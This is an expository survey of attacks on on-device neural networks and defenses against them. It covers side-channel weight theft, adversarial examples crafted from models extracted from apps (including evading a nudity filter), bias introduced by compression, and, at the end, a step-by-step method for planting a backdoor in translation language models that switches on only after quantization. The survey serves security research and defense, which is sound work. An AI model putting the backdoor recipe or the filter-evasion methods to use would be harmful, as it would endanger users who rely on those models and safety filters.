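Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, describe cache attacks that reveal a network's architecture through the mathematical libraries it shares with other programs. They also describe a timing attack on networks that skip multiplications by zero to save work. The number of zeros depends on the input, so the running time can reveal which class the network chose. Some pruned networks run faster because they skip zeros, so they can leak information in the same way.

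### How much of a trained model can an attacker recover?

In November 2026, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues argued in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that extracting weights this way is much harder than earlier results suggest. Three of the eight authors had worked on both *BarraCUDA* and *Kraken*, so this is partly a correction from within the same group.

A simulated attacker saw the exact number of 1-bits or bit flips, without noise. Under these ideal conditions, fewer than ten measurements reveal a complete key of AES, a standard encryption method. But for an eight-layer image network, 150,000 measurements did not reveal every weight exactly.

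One reason is rounding. A 16-bit floating-point number has only about three significant decimal digits, so adding either 0.11 or 0.12 to 512 gives 512. Two neighboring weights can therefore produce the same total and the same signal. If this happens for every input, no number of measurements will distinguish them. The other reason is that correlation depends on variation in the values, which decreases in deeper layers.

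Stealing a model rarely requires recovering its exact weights, though. Qaiss and colleagues used 5,000 noise-free measurements to build a copy of the eight-layer network that was as accurate as the original. An 11-layer network took 20,000 measurements. For a 21-layer network, 200,000 were not enough, and the computation cost more than $5,000.

Noise made the task far harder. The researchers estimated the noise in *BarraCUDA*'s measurements and simulated an attack on a trained EfficientNet in which the attacker relied on her own earlier guesses. After 12.24 million measurements, she had recovered the exact values of 33.9% of the weights in the first layer and 1.74% in the second.

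This weakens *BarraCUDA*'s suggestion that a rich enough attacker could extract a whole model. The experiments used random weights instead of trained ones. According to Qaiss and colleagues, they also supplied the correct earlier weights at each step, so mistakes could not accumulate. The experiments still show that the chip leaks information about individual weights.

The rounding argument doesn't apply to the 8-bit results from the Orin Nano, because the chip adds the products as integers, without rounding. Qaiss and colleagues did not test integer models and accept that they may be easier to attack. But *BarraCUDA* and *Kraken* each recovered 8-bit weights from only one layer, so nobody has shown that the method works on every layer of a trained 8-bit network either.

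The other two targets are unaffected. *TPUXtract* doesn't need the weights, and Qaiss and colleagues assume their attacker already knows the architecture. The attack on the Raspberry Pi recognizes learned patterns in the output of a public model, so it has no weights to extract. For now, someone using a private language model on a device that others can touch may have more reason to worry than the company that trained the model.

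### Hiding the signal

Nvidia responded to *BarraCUDA* by recommending that users prevent physical access. Metal shielding would stop measurement from a distance, but an attacker who has the device can remove the shielding.

*Shuffling* performs the multiplications in a random order, so the attacker doesn't know which weight she is measuring. With nine weights, the right one appears at a given moment only one time in nine. The correlation falls to about a ninth, and the attacker needs roughly 81 times as many measurements, unless she can combine the nine moments. Shuffling suits chips that do one multiplication at a time, but the Edge TPU does many at once and developers can't control their order.

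*Masking* splits each secret value into random parts. The value 38 might become 90 and −52 in one run, and 11 and 27 in the next, so neither part alone correlates with the secret. The chip has to do the multiplications for each part separately, which at least doubles that work, and steps such as ReLU need special treatment because they depend on the sign of the whole value. Horvath and colleagues warn that real-time systems may not be able to tolerate the slowdown. An attacker can also get around masking by combining measurements of both parts, but this takes more measurements.

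In *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), some of the *TPUXtract* researchers proposed a defense for Edge TPUs already in use. The developer trains several versions of each protected layer, with different weights but nearly the same accuracy, and the device picks one version of each at random every time it runs the network. Two versions of each of three layers give eight possible networks. The Edge TPU can't follow an instruction such as "if version 2, use these weights", so for the convolutional layers in image networks it calculates every version, multiplies the chosen result by 1 and the others by 0, and adds the products.

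This makes inference much slower. Protecting only the first two layers of an EfficientNet model, with three versions of each layer, raised the time per image from 19.5 to 62.0 milliseconds. The model file grew by only 4%, and accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points.

The team judged the protection with a statistical test that compares recordings for one fixed input with recordings for random inputs. A score above 4.5 means the chip detectably leaks. In a small network for handwritten digits, using two versions of each layer cut the second layer's score from 312 to 101, but the first layer's only from 155 to 152. With eight much more dissimilar versions, scores for most of the second layer fell below 4.5, but the first layer's still reached 42. The test with eight versions used a fifth as many recordings, which by itself would lower the scores by more than half. The test also doesn't measure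 how much longer a thief would need with the protection in place.

The first layer scores badly because it handles the user's input directly and the defense randomizes only the weights. The defense would make a developer's model harder to steal from an Edge TPU, but it would not protect a patient's medical image processed on the same chip.

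## Using a copied model to mislead other devices

An attacker with white-box access to one copy of a model can calculate adversarial examples and use them against other devices that run the same model.

### From weights to a misleading picture

During training, a number called the *loss* measures how wrong the network's answers are. The *gradient* of the loss shows how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker can do the same calculation for the picture. She keeps the weights fixed, finds out how the loss depends on each pixel, and shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that makes the answer worse:

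x′ = x + e · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original picture, L is the loss for the correct answer, ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and e is the size of the change. The sign for each pixel is +1 if brightening it raises the loss and −1 if brightening it lowers the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method.

Suppose a very simple model multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight, adds up the products, and reports a stop sign if the total is positive. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, the weights have an average size of 0.01, and e is 4/255. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. The score falls by

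4/255 × 10,000 × 0.01 ≈ 1.6

The picture's score falls from 0.8 to about −0.8, so the model no longer detects a stop sign. No pixel has changed by more than 4 of 255 brightness steps, which a person would hardly notice. The attacker's changes all push the score down, whereas random noise of the same strength would typically shift it by only about 0.016 because most of its effects cancel out.

In a deep network, the gradient changes as the picture changes, so attackers usually alter the picture in many small steps. In this method, called projected gradient descent (PGD), they recalculate the gradient after each step and, if the picture differs too much from the original, bring it back within the allowed limit. To get a particular wrong answer, they lower the loss for that answer instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

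### Restoring the missing gradients

Most models taken from apps can't at first be used to calculate gradients. LiteRT doesn't provide them because a phone needs only the model's outputs. Quantization is another obstacle, because rounding turns a smooth function into a series of flat steps. Within a step, a tiny change to a pixel doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero.

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*, considered it impossible to turn a LiteRT model back into a trainable one, because quantization discards the original weights. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, did so for most of the models they tried. The original weights are lost, but the attacker doesn't need them, because the victim's phone uses the rounded weights stored in the model file.

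The REOM tool translates the model into the exchange format ONNX and from there into PyTorch. Along the way, it converts the stored integers back into ordinary decimal numbers and replaces operations designed for phones with combinations of basic ones. For an unsupported operation, it looks for one with a similar name and checks on 100 random inputs that the results nearly match. Existing converters could handle only 16 of 244 models from Google Play apps, while REOM handled 226. The other 18 contained custom operations for which it found no match.

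Zhou and colleagues then compared attacks calculated on the rebuilt model with those calculated on a look-alike, a similar public model retrained for the same task. Their headline result is a rise in success from 10.23% with the look-alike to 89.03% with the rebuilt model, using changes a hundred times smaller, but it comes from only one of nine models. With changes that small, PGD fooled the other eight on 0.6% to 72% of pictures. With the larger changes, attacks through the rebuilt models fooled all nine originals on at least 96% of pictures, compared with 2% to 41% for the look-alikes. An exact copy therefore helps the attacker greatly, though some models may still require larger changes.

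The attacker also needs the app's code for preparing inputs and interpreting outputs. Wu, Liang and colleagues built a tool that rebuilds the model and recovers this code automatically (*Automation Slicing and Testing for in-App Deep Learning Models*, 2022). They later published it as *TIM* (2024). Half of the reconstructions took 17 seconds or less.

Wu and colleagues rebuilt 100 commercial models and found 56 vulnerable. They counted a classifier as vulnerable if PGD changed more than 60% of its answers. Tsiatsikas and colleagues give the share for *TIM* as 47%. Neither figure is a good measure of danger to users, because 54 of the 100 models apply artistic styles to photographs, and a successful attack on one of those produces an ugly picture.

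### Early attacks on real apps

Before these tools were available, researchers had to work around the missing gradients. In *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen (2022) exploited developers' habit of adapting free public models. They compared the layers and weights of an app's model with those of public models to find its origin. They then retrained the public version to distinguish only the class they wanted to attack from the class that the app's model most often confused with it. They could compute gradients on this retrained model, and images that fooled it often fooled the app.

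Huang and Chen collected 63,112 apps, found 53 with models adapted in this way, and successfully attacked 38 of them. A skin cancer app misclassified 47 of 50 altered pictures of melanoma, a traffic-sign app 38 of 50 stop signs, and a cash-recognition app 28 of 50 pictures of 500-rupee notes. The 15 failures are weak evidence that those apps are robust, because in some cases the list of labels was missing, and in others the researchers couldn't find enough training pictures for a rare task such as recognizing prostate cancer.

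Deng and colleagues searched 62,583 apps and found 245 distinct models. Standard attacks defeated only 16 of them (6.53%), meaning that they fooled each of these models on at least 80% of the test pictures. Only 21 models accepted the standard attacks without further preparation, and all 16 defeated models were among those 21. The overall percentage is low mainly because the attack software lacked information about the other models' inputs.

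To supply what was missing, their own tool traced each app's code backward from the model call to determine how the app prepares pictures, and forward to determine what the outputs mean. It then gathered suitable test pictures from public datasets and search engines. This raised the total to 116 models (47.35%).

Some models wouldn't run outside their apps, so the team queried them through the apps. They used 50,000 queries to train an imitation of the model in a dash-cam app that recognizes traffic lights, and eight of the ten pictures they made with the imitation fooled the original. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe another team's similar attack, which succeeded 66.60% of the time on average across ten apps.

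### How one copy endangers the others

These studies all tested whether a model could be fooled, but a more recent one also tested the effect on a recipient's phone. SafetyCore is a Google service that checks pictures for nudity on Android phones, and Google Messages blurs the pictures it flags. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) found the unencrypted model on a Pixel 6, restored its gradients with REOM and used PGD to alter three harmless pictures. When they sent these to an Android phone, Google Messages blurred all three.

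For ethical reasons, the researchers, who work at Skyld AI, didn't demonstrate the more worrying case, in which an explicit picture passes unblurred. That attack would use the same calculation with the goal reversed. But three pictures are too few to establish their broader claim that an attacker could get any picture past the filter. They had to save the pictures in a lossless format because JPEG compression would have removed some of the changes. The attack therefore depends on how the messaging app processes the pictures it sends.

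Apple's text-message filter has a similar weakness, which can be exploited without gradients. Agyemang and colleagues inserted invisible characters between the letters of 20 messages that the Indian-English version had correctly labeled as promotional or transactional. This changed the model's label for 13 of them. Identical copies of the model from iPhone software, iPad software and a test device gave exactly the same outputs. The team measured the model's labels, not whether messages reached an inbox. Scammers might not need invisible characters, since Apple's filters labeled eight or nine of ten unaltered phishing messages as transactional.

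*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how running identical copies of a model affects defenses against cross-device attacks, which the paper calls "cross-node attacks". Many defenses look effective in tests where the attacker doesn't know the defended model. But when every device runs the same model, the attacker can take the defended version from her own phone and practice on it until she succeeds.

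One defense is adversarial training, which adds altered pictures with their correct labels to the training data, but the attacker can then calculate new pictures against the retrained model. Another defense makes the network's calculations partly random, so a picture that fools it once may fail the next time. But the attacker can run her copy repeatedly to find a picture that usually works, or send the same picture several times.

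In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training stopped none of the cross-device attacks. The randomized network stopped at most 5.19%, and only 0.78% when the attacker had ten tries. Adversarial training did better in Deng and colleagues' tests on 20 models from real apps, where it lowered attack success by 37.5% on average, though that would still leave most of the attacks working.

### A different model for every device

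Zhang and colleagues propose giving each device its own variant of the model. The variants have to give different answers for altered pictures but the same answers for ordinary ones. Rearranging the layers isn't enough, because two networks that give the same answer to every input will be fooled by the same pictures, even if their internal structures differ.

The VeilNN method first adds groups of neurons whose effects cancel out, as if one added 3 to a result and another subtracted 3. It then changes the weights at random, differently for each device, which shifts the boundaries between classes. It also splits, inserts and merges layers so that an attacker can't easily recover the original model by comparing variants.

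The paper offers a mathematical argument that the success of an attack carried from one variant to another is at most

κ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the changes that most affect each variant, and κ depends on the task. If both variants are most sensitive to the same change, cos θ is 1. The derivation assumes that VeilNN makes only small adjustments to a set of numbers called singular values, which describe how strongly a layer responds to different patterns. But if it changed each of them by at most 10%, cos θ would still be at least 0.98. The formula therefore promises almost no protection, and the case for VeilNN rests on the experiments.

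Those experiments used standard research models and image datasets. VeilNN cut attack success by an average of 49.19% across five kinds of attack, so about half of the attacks still worked. The largest cut was 81.19%. Protection weakened as the attacker made larger changes to the pictures. In one comparison, the share of attacks that failed dropped from 56.92% to 35.29%. Retraining a separate model for each device did somewhat worse, with the share dropping from 44.29% to 29.83%. VeilNN reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by 3.29% on average.

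How much a 50% failure rate hinders an attacker depends on their aim. An attacker who wants to fool one particular phone may have to try several pictures, while one who sends a picture to a million phones may be satisfied with fooling half of them.

VeilNN also requires the developer to keep the original model secret. Attacks made with the original succeeded 80.03% of the time, compared with 45.51% for attacks made with only one device's variant. A developer who has already shipped the original to every customer can't take it back, and would probably have to train a new model before creating variants. App stores normally send everyone the same package, so the developer would also need to deliver each variant separately after installation. An attacker could also buy ten phones and look for a picture that fools all ten variants. That picture would probably work better on an eleventh phone than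 a picture made for just one variant.

### Who would deliver the misleading input?

Huang and colleagues call adversarial attacks on deployed apps impracticable because an attacker with a copied model still can't choose what a phone's owner photographs.

This objection is very strong for the skin cancer app. Huang and Chen altered digital pictures, so to harm a patient this way, an attacker would have to change her photograph between the camera and the model. Anyone with that much control over her phone could just change the diagnosis on the screen. Their result shows that 38 apps had fragile models, but not that strangers could easily harm the people who used them. The cash-recognition app is less clear, since a stranger may hand a blind user the banknote. But fooling the app with a digital picture doesn't show that a printed pattern on a real note would work.

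The objection also assumes that the owner is the victim. In a loan app's liveness check, the applicant may be the one cheating, and she controls the camera. She could try to modify the app, but some apps check for tampering. Deng and colleagues make a similar argument about a nudity filter they found in 19 social and video apps. If a user disables the filter on her own phone, the recipient's filter may still block the picture, but a suitably altered picture could pass both.

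The objection is weakest for messaging apps, because their purpose is to receive pictures and texts from other people. The sender chooses the input, and the recipient's phone may process it before the recipient sees it.

Camera apps fall in between, because the owner decides where to point the phone but other people may have arranged the scene. Wu and colleagues used a rebuilt model to design a patterned tablecloth for an app that recognizes hot dogs. Placing a knife on the cloth raised the app's confidence that the knife was a hot dog from about 0.01 to 0.97. They also designed a background of dotted lines for printed receipts, which lowered a receipt scanner's confidence from 0.99 to about 0.10 while leaving the text readable. They suggest a competitor could arrange for a printing company to use this background.

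Physical attacks like these are harder than changing pixels in a file because the pattern has to work from different distances and angles. The team therefore designed the tablecloth using 50 images of the knife at different sizes and rotations. The pattern is also visible, although a diner has little reason to suspect a tablecloth. Strangers have more opportunities to attack street cameras and cars, and often nobody is looking at the picture when the model misreads it.

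## What compression does to a model's errors and robustness

An attacker who copies a model from a phone or camera usually gets a compressed one. Compression changes the weights, which could make the model easier or harder to fool and could make attacks designed on the full-precision version less effective. It could also cause new errors on particular groups or rare cases while average accuracy barely changes. Studies disagree about robustness, largely because several standard attacks don't work properly on quantized models, which can make those models seem more robust than they are.

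### Are compressed models harder to fool?

Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, compared full-precision, 16-bit and 8-bit versions of three small image models of the kind that run on microcontrollers. One model sorts the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, into ten classes. Quantizing it to 8 bits lowered its accuracy on unaltered images only from 88.3% to 87.5%. Under the Square attack, which changes random squares of an image and keeps the changes that increase the model's error, accuracy fell to 6.1% at full precision but only to 82.3% at 8 bits. Costa and Pinto concluded that 8-bit models are generally more robust.

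Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, found no such advantage. Their networks use recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG) to identify which of four movements a person is imagining. The PGD attack cut the accuracy of one network from 57.4% to 22.8% at full precision, to 22.6% after 8-bit quantization and to 23.6% after they pruned half of its weights. A second network was about 42% accurate under attack in every version.

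The first network reached its highest accuracy under attack, 24.0%, after pruning removed 70% of its weights. But that version was only 26.0% accurate without an attack, and guessing would be 25% accurate. Accuracy under attack therefore means little without the accuracy when there is no attack.

Pruning also made little difference to robustness in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* by Dangarikar and Merkel (2026). They adversarially trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, then pruned up to 80% of its weights. Its accuracy under PGD attack stayed between 89.6% and 92.3%. One earlier study they review found that heavy pruning reduces robustness, while two others found that pruning improves it. Digit recognition is easy enough that the network has weights to spare, so the result may not hold for harder tasks.

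Dangarikar and Merkel also set random weights to zero to imitate faulty hardware. The network with adversarial training began to fail at lower fault rates than one with ordinary training, so a defense against misleading pictures may make a device more sensitive to failing memory. With 40% of the remaining weights set to zero, average accuracy was 70% for the unpruned network, 94% after 40% pruning and 72% after 80% pruning. But there were only five runs, and the unpruned network's results had a standard deviation of 31 points, so the averages don't show which pruning level tolerates faults best. Random faults are much milder than bit flips that an attacker aims at the most important weights.

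### Why an attack can fail on a fragile model

As with the models taken from apps, rounding can make gradients zero, which leaves a gradient attack with no direction to follow. Suppose a quantized layer stores its activations in steps of 0.1. A very small change to a pixel might raise an activation from 0.32 to 0.33, but both round to 0.3, so the output stays the same. A slightly larger change that raises the activation to 0.36, which rounds to 0.4, might still fool the model. *Gradient masking* means that a model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though there are misleading inputs close to the original.

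Rounding only the weights doesn't flatten the gradient an attacker follows, because the weights stay fixed while the attacker changes the picture. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) traced severe gradient masking to the rounding of activations and concluded that quantization offers no robust protection.

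Attacks that only query the model can fail for the same reason. The ZOO attack estimates the slope for a pixel by moving it a small distance h in both directions and comparing the results:

slope ≈ (f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h

ZOO estimates gradients from the difference between two model outputs, so the estimate is zero if rounding makes the outputs equal. When Costa and Pinto ran ZOO on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model, accuracy stayed at 87.5% because the attack hadn't changed any pixels. The unchanged accuracy reflects a problem with the attack and isn't evidence that the model is robust.

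A network's extreme confidence can also mask its gradients. Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, studied networks whose weights are all −1 or 1. PGD reduced a full-precision network's accuracy to 0%, but its binary counterpart's only to 27%, or to 18% when they restarted the attack from 20 random points.

Suppose such a network gives the correct class a score of 200 and the only other class a score of 0. Softmax, the standard way to convert scores into probabilities, gives the wrong class a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The gradient is proportional to this probability, and a 32-bit floating-point number stores a value that small as 0. If the attacker multiplies both scores by 0.01 before applying softmax, they become 2 and 0, and the wrong class gets a probability of 0.12. The correct class still has the higher score,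 so the model's answer is unchanged, but the gradient is now large enough to use. With this kind of rescaling, Gupta and Ajanthan's attacks succeeded almost every time.

There are several ways to check for masking:

- **Straight-through gradients.** The attacker calculates the model's output with rounding but treats each rounding step as if it had a slope of 1 when she calculates the gradient. PGD then has a direction to follow. The direction is approximate, so a failed attack still doesn't prove that the model is robust. Rebuilding a phone's model with ordinary decimal numbers, as Zhou and colleagues did with REOM, serves the same purpose.
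- **Transfer attacks.** The attacker designs pictures on a full-precision model and tries them on the compressed one. If they do more damage than an attack on the compressed model itself, the direct attack is failing. Gupta and Ajanthan's binary networks showed this pattern.
- **Query attacks that use only the final answer.** The Boundary attack starts with a picture that already fools the model and moves it toward the original for as long as it keeps fooling the model. It needs no slopes.

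The Boundary attack reduced the accuracy of Costa and Pinto's CIFAR-10 model to 7.7% at full precision and 6.5% at 8 bits, but the changes to the images were about seven times as large at 8 bits. Either fooling the quantized model requires larger changes, as Costa and Pinto believe, or the attack is less effective at finding small ones when the model is quantized.

### Do attacks on the full-precision model work on the compressed one?

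For an attacker this may matter more than direct robustness, because the original of a compressed model is sometimes public. The results of Costa and Pinto on CIFAR-10 show how much depends on the attack. The figures are the model's accuracy under attack:

| Attack | Full-precision model | 8-bit model, attacked directly | 8-bit model, using pictures designed on the full-precision model |
|---|---|---|---|
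| Square (L∞ version) | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| ZOO | 24.7% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Boundary | 7.7% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| DeepFool | 6.6% | Not possible | 78.4% |
| AutoAttack | 7.1% | Not possible | 9.8% |

DeepFool looks for the smallest change that fools the full-precision model. Its pictures lie just across that model's boundary between two classes, so even a slight shift of the boundary, in almost any direction, could make many of the answers correct again. This could explain the 78.4%, which Costa and Pinto take as further evidence that quantization moves the boundaries away from the pictures. Two of the four attacks in AutoAttack keep increasing the model's error within the allowed amount of change. AutoAttack's pictures fooled the 8-bit model almost as often as the full-precision model.

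Rounding can erase or enlarge an attacker's change as it passes through the network. For example, a layer that rounds to the nearest 0.1 turns 0.32 into 0.3 and 0.36 into 0.4, so a change of 0.04 becomes a change of 0.1.

Bernhard and colleagues found that attacks transferred poorly between models with different bit widths and suggested combining several such models as a defense. They used low precision during training, so their models probably differed more from the full-precision ones than models rounded after training do.

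Both studies give differences between the gradients as a partial explanation. Costa and Pinto measured the cosine of the angle between the full-precision and quantized gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.99 for a model that detects diseases of coffee plants but 0.00 for the other two. The zeros are hard to believe because the 16-bit CIFAR-10 model also had a cosine of 0.00, yet PGD attack images generated with the full-precision model fooled both versions equally at every attack strength.

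Rehman and Shafique measured a cosine of 0.998 after 8-bit quantization and 0.921 after 50% pruning. They summarized transfer in one number:

transfer efficiency = (ordinary accuracy − accuracy under transferred attack) / (ordinary accuracy − accuracy under direct attack)

The 8-bit network scored 57.42% without an attack, 22.78% under an attack designed on the full-precision network and 22.57% under a direct attack. The transferred attack therefore lowered the score by 34.64 points and the direct attack by 34.85, which gives a transfer efficiency of 0.994. The efficiency was 0.963 for the half-pruned network, so pruning weakened transfer a little, but far too little to count as a defense.

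In *Breaking TinyML*, Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) argue that standard attacks are the wrong test for quantized models. Their attacker, who doesn't need the original model, sends the device 50,000 images and trains a full-precision imitation on its outputs. Sending the images takes between half an hour and 3.4 hours, depending on the chip. The attacker then runs PGD on the imitation and sends the resulting images to the device. On CIFAR-10, this reduced accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0% for the 8-bit model and from 84.8% to 40.2% for the full-precision one.

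The new attack did almost equal damage to the full-precision and 8-bit versions of the model. The team describes it as specific to quantized hardware because other attacks work better on full-precision models, but a simpler explanation is that the two versions are about equally fragile and that ZOO and Square were failing on the 8-bit one. The comparison with Square also favors the new attack, because it could change each pixel by about three times as much as the version of Square in the table. On a model that detects whether a person is in the picture, the new attack lowered 8-bit accuracy by at most 12.7 points.

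Even extreme quantization may not stop an adversarial patch, which strongly alters a small area of the image. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) reports that one kind of patch succeeded 49.87% of the time against a 2-bit model. A patch is also easier to print and carry past a camera than a faint change to every pixel.

These results give developers little reason to count 8-bit quantization as a defense. It makes some attacks harder, but an attacker with the original model or a good imitation can usually get around this.

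### Which new errors does average accuracy hide?

For *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 networks at each level of pruning on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Pruning 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy from 76.7% to 72.6%. In 637 classes, the change in accuracy differed significantly from the average. Some of these classes did relatively well, but the losses were larger and more concentrated than the gains.

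Quantization had a smaller effect. With 8-bit integers throughout, average accuracy was 76.5%, and 119 of the 1,000 classes differed significantly. At the researchers' 5% significance threshold, about 50 classes would pass by chance, so the count overstates the effect of 8-bit quantization.

The pictures on which pruned and unpruned networks disagreed were hard even for the unpruned networks, which got only 40% of them right. People who examined a sample judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of these pictures, compared with 9% of the others, so some of the apparent damage from pruning reflects bad labels.

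An average can easily conceal a serious loss. Suppose a car's model gets tested on 10,000 pictures, of which 200 (2%) show wheelchair users. Before compression, it recognizes 180 of the 200, or 90%. After compression, it recognizes 150, or 75%. The loss of 15 points in this class lowers overall accuracy by only

0.02 × 15 = 0.3 points

If the model also makes 20 more errors on the other 9,800 pictures, overall accuracy falls by 0.5 points, which many developers would accept. But 30 of the 50 additional errors are on pictures of wheelchair users, whom the model now misses two and a half times as often. With the same rate of loss on a test set of 1,000 pictures, the model would recognize 15 wheelchair users instead of 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

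In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) looked for such effects among groups of people. They trained networks to identify blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training data, compared with 14% for blond women. After 95% pruning, the rate at which the networks wrongly labeled men as blond rose by 49.5%, compared with 6.3% for women.

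These are relative increases from low starting points. The rate rose from 0.93% to about 1.4% for men, and from 4.1% to about 4.4% for women. The total error rate grew by nearly the same proportion for both, 24.5% and 24.7%. The increase differed more by age, at 36% for older people and 21% for younger ones. The unpruned networks already missed 63% of blond men, a much larger problem than anything pruning added.

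Later work partly confirmed the pattern. *Prune Responsibly* (2020) reports larger accuracy losses for underrepresented and complex classes after controlling for the type of model, dataset and pruning method. Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, relate such losses to the size of a group's gradients and the group's distance from the boundary between classes. If a group's pictures lie close to the boundary, a small change in the weights can push many of them across.

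But Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, pruned 90% to 95% of a network's weights without a significant increase in bias. They used the same celebrity photographs but trained for longer, and they removed the smallest weights across the whole network instead of removing the same share from each layer. They measured how much a model exaggerates existing associations. For example, if men are 80% of the people with a double chin but 85% of the people the model labels as having one, the exaggeration is 0.05.

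This result doesn't directly contradict the earlier one, because it doesn't measure error rates and most of the networks learned 40 features at once. Even before pruning, networks that learned a single feature, like those in the 2020 study, showed about three times as much exaggeration for some features as networks that learned 40 together. Careful training and pruning can therefore avoid much of the harm. But beyond 95% pruning, bias rose for some groups even though average accuracy remained higher than in the unpruned network.

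More recent studies show that the harm depends on the kind of compression. *CropCop* (Ahmed and Abbas, 2026) followed a model that classifies 120 plant conditions from a large network to the final 8-bit file. Accuracy fell only from 98.51% to 98.46%. However, F1, which combines the share of a class's pictures that the model finds with the share of its labels for that class that are right, fell by 2.6 to 2.8 points on average in classes with fewer than 200 training pictures. It hardly changed in the others. Nearly all of the loss came from replacing the large network with a smaller student, which lowered F1 by 0.60 points averaged over all classes. Quantization and the final conversion together lowered it by 0.04.

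Quantization did much more damage in *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* by Kotla and Gomez (2026). Quantizing four networks that classify breast lesions as malignant or benign lowered their accuracy by 1.0 to 6.5 points. ViT-B/16 lost 6.4 points of accuracy, but its F1 score fell from 61.3 to 23.7, which suggests that it had largely stopped recognizing one of the two classes. F1 also varied widely between training runs.

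Evidence on whether quantization makes language models more biased is mixed. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that stronger quantization made generated answers favor particular groups more often, but changed measures based on the model's probabilities by less than 2%. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), one quantization method lowered a 7-billion-weight model's score on comments about particular groups by 0.060. Its overall score fell by 0.057, so almost none of the loss was specific to those groups.

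### Testing the file that ships

A developer can't infer these effects from tests of the full-precision model. *Assessing the Potential for Catastrophic Failure in Dynamic Post-Training Quantization* (2025) describes two models that had the same architecture and similar full-precision scores but differed by up to 25% once quantized. A quantization-conditioned backdoor would also not show up in a test of the full-precision model. The developer therefore has to test the exact file that goes onto the device, with the app's code for preparing inputs, on the kind of chip that will run it.

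That test should compare individual answers as well as averages. Ahmed and Abbas ran their final file on 16,363 pictures, though on a server rather than a phone, and only six answers differed from those of the previous conversion stage. When Rehman and Shafique moved their simulated 8-bit networks to a real Jetson board, 2% to 5% of the answers changed, while accuracy changed by less than one point.

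Developers should report accuracy for each class and relevant group, along with the number of test examples used to measure it. Where a mistake could injure someone, they may have to collect more examples of a rare group before its accuracy figure is informative.

Comparing a model's answers before and after compression also helps when correct labels are scarce. Kotla and Gomez flagged cases in which the full-precision and 8-bit networks gave very different probabilities. For one network, these made up 18% of all cases, even though its accuracy had fallen by only one point. The 8-bit networks were right in 26% to 45% of the flagged cases. With only two classes, this mostly means that the full-precision network was right more often when the two disagreed. The comparison doesn't show which answer is correct, but an expert can review the flagged cases first, as Hooker and colleagues proposed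 for pruned models.

To measure robustness, the developer should combine PGD with straight-through gradients, adversarial images made using the full-precision model, and a query attack on the compressed model file that uses only its final answers. All three attacks should have the same limit on how much they can change an image, and an image should count as a failure if any of them succeeds. Costa and Pinto's 8-bit CIFAR-10 model appears to keep 82.3% accuracy when tested with the Square attack alone, but it keeps at most 9.8% when the AutoAttack images are added, even though those images involve smaller changes. Each version shipped for a different chip needs its own tests.

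## Models altered before, during or after installation

Testing the exact file that ships can reveal accidental damage from compression, but an attacker may also alter the model deliberately. This can happen before the developer receives the model, while a tool quantizes it, after it reaches the device, or in the device's memory while it runs. Altering the model before installation lets an attacker affect many devices without access to any of them. There seems to be no documented case of these attacks outside research.

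### A backdoor that quantization switches on

Developers often download a free model, test it, and then quantize it for their product. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, August 2026) describes how an attacker can exploit the fact that testing comes before quantization by publishing a model, without access to the device or the quantization tool.

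The attack works because many full-precision weights round to the same integer. It has three stages:

1. The attacker trains the model to misbehave and quantizes it.
2. For each weight, she calculates which full-precision values would round to the same integer. If the stored value is ŵ and the scale is s, these run from ŵ − s/2 to ŵ + s/2.
3. She trains the full-precision model on clean data until it behaves well again. Whenever a weight leaves its range, she moves it back to the nearest end.

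The repaired model passes a full-precision test, but quantizing it produces exactly the same integers as quantizing the malicious one.

If a model's weights lie between −1 and 1, the repair can move an 8-bit weight only about 0.004 from its stored value. Such small shifts can still change the model's behavior because a network adds up many products. If a layer computes a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, each equal to 1, and every weight shifts by 0.004 in the same direction, the sum changes by 4. At 4 bits, each weight can shift by about 0.071 and the sum by about 71.

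Dardini and colleagues tested the attack on NLLB and M2M100, two translation models from Meta with a little over a billion weights each. They trained the models to swap the words for "ally" and "enemy" when translating military radio messages from English into Ukrainian. In full precision, neither model swapped any of these terms. After 8-bit quantization, NLLB swapped 56% of them and M2M100 swapped 83%. After quantization to NF4, a 4-bit format, NLLB swapped 82% and M2M100 swapped 85%.

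A careful tester might have noticed a problem, because general translation quality fell by two to six points on a 100-point scale when the models were quantized. The researchers generated their messages from templates, which may have made the swap easier to learn than it would be in real radio traffic.

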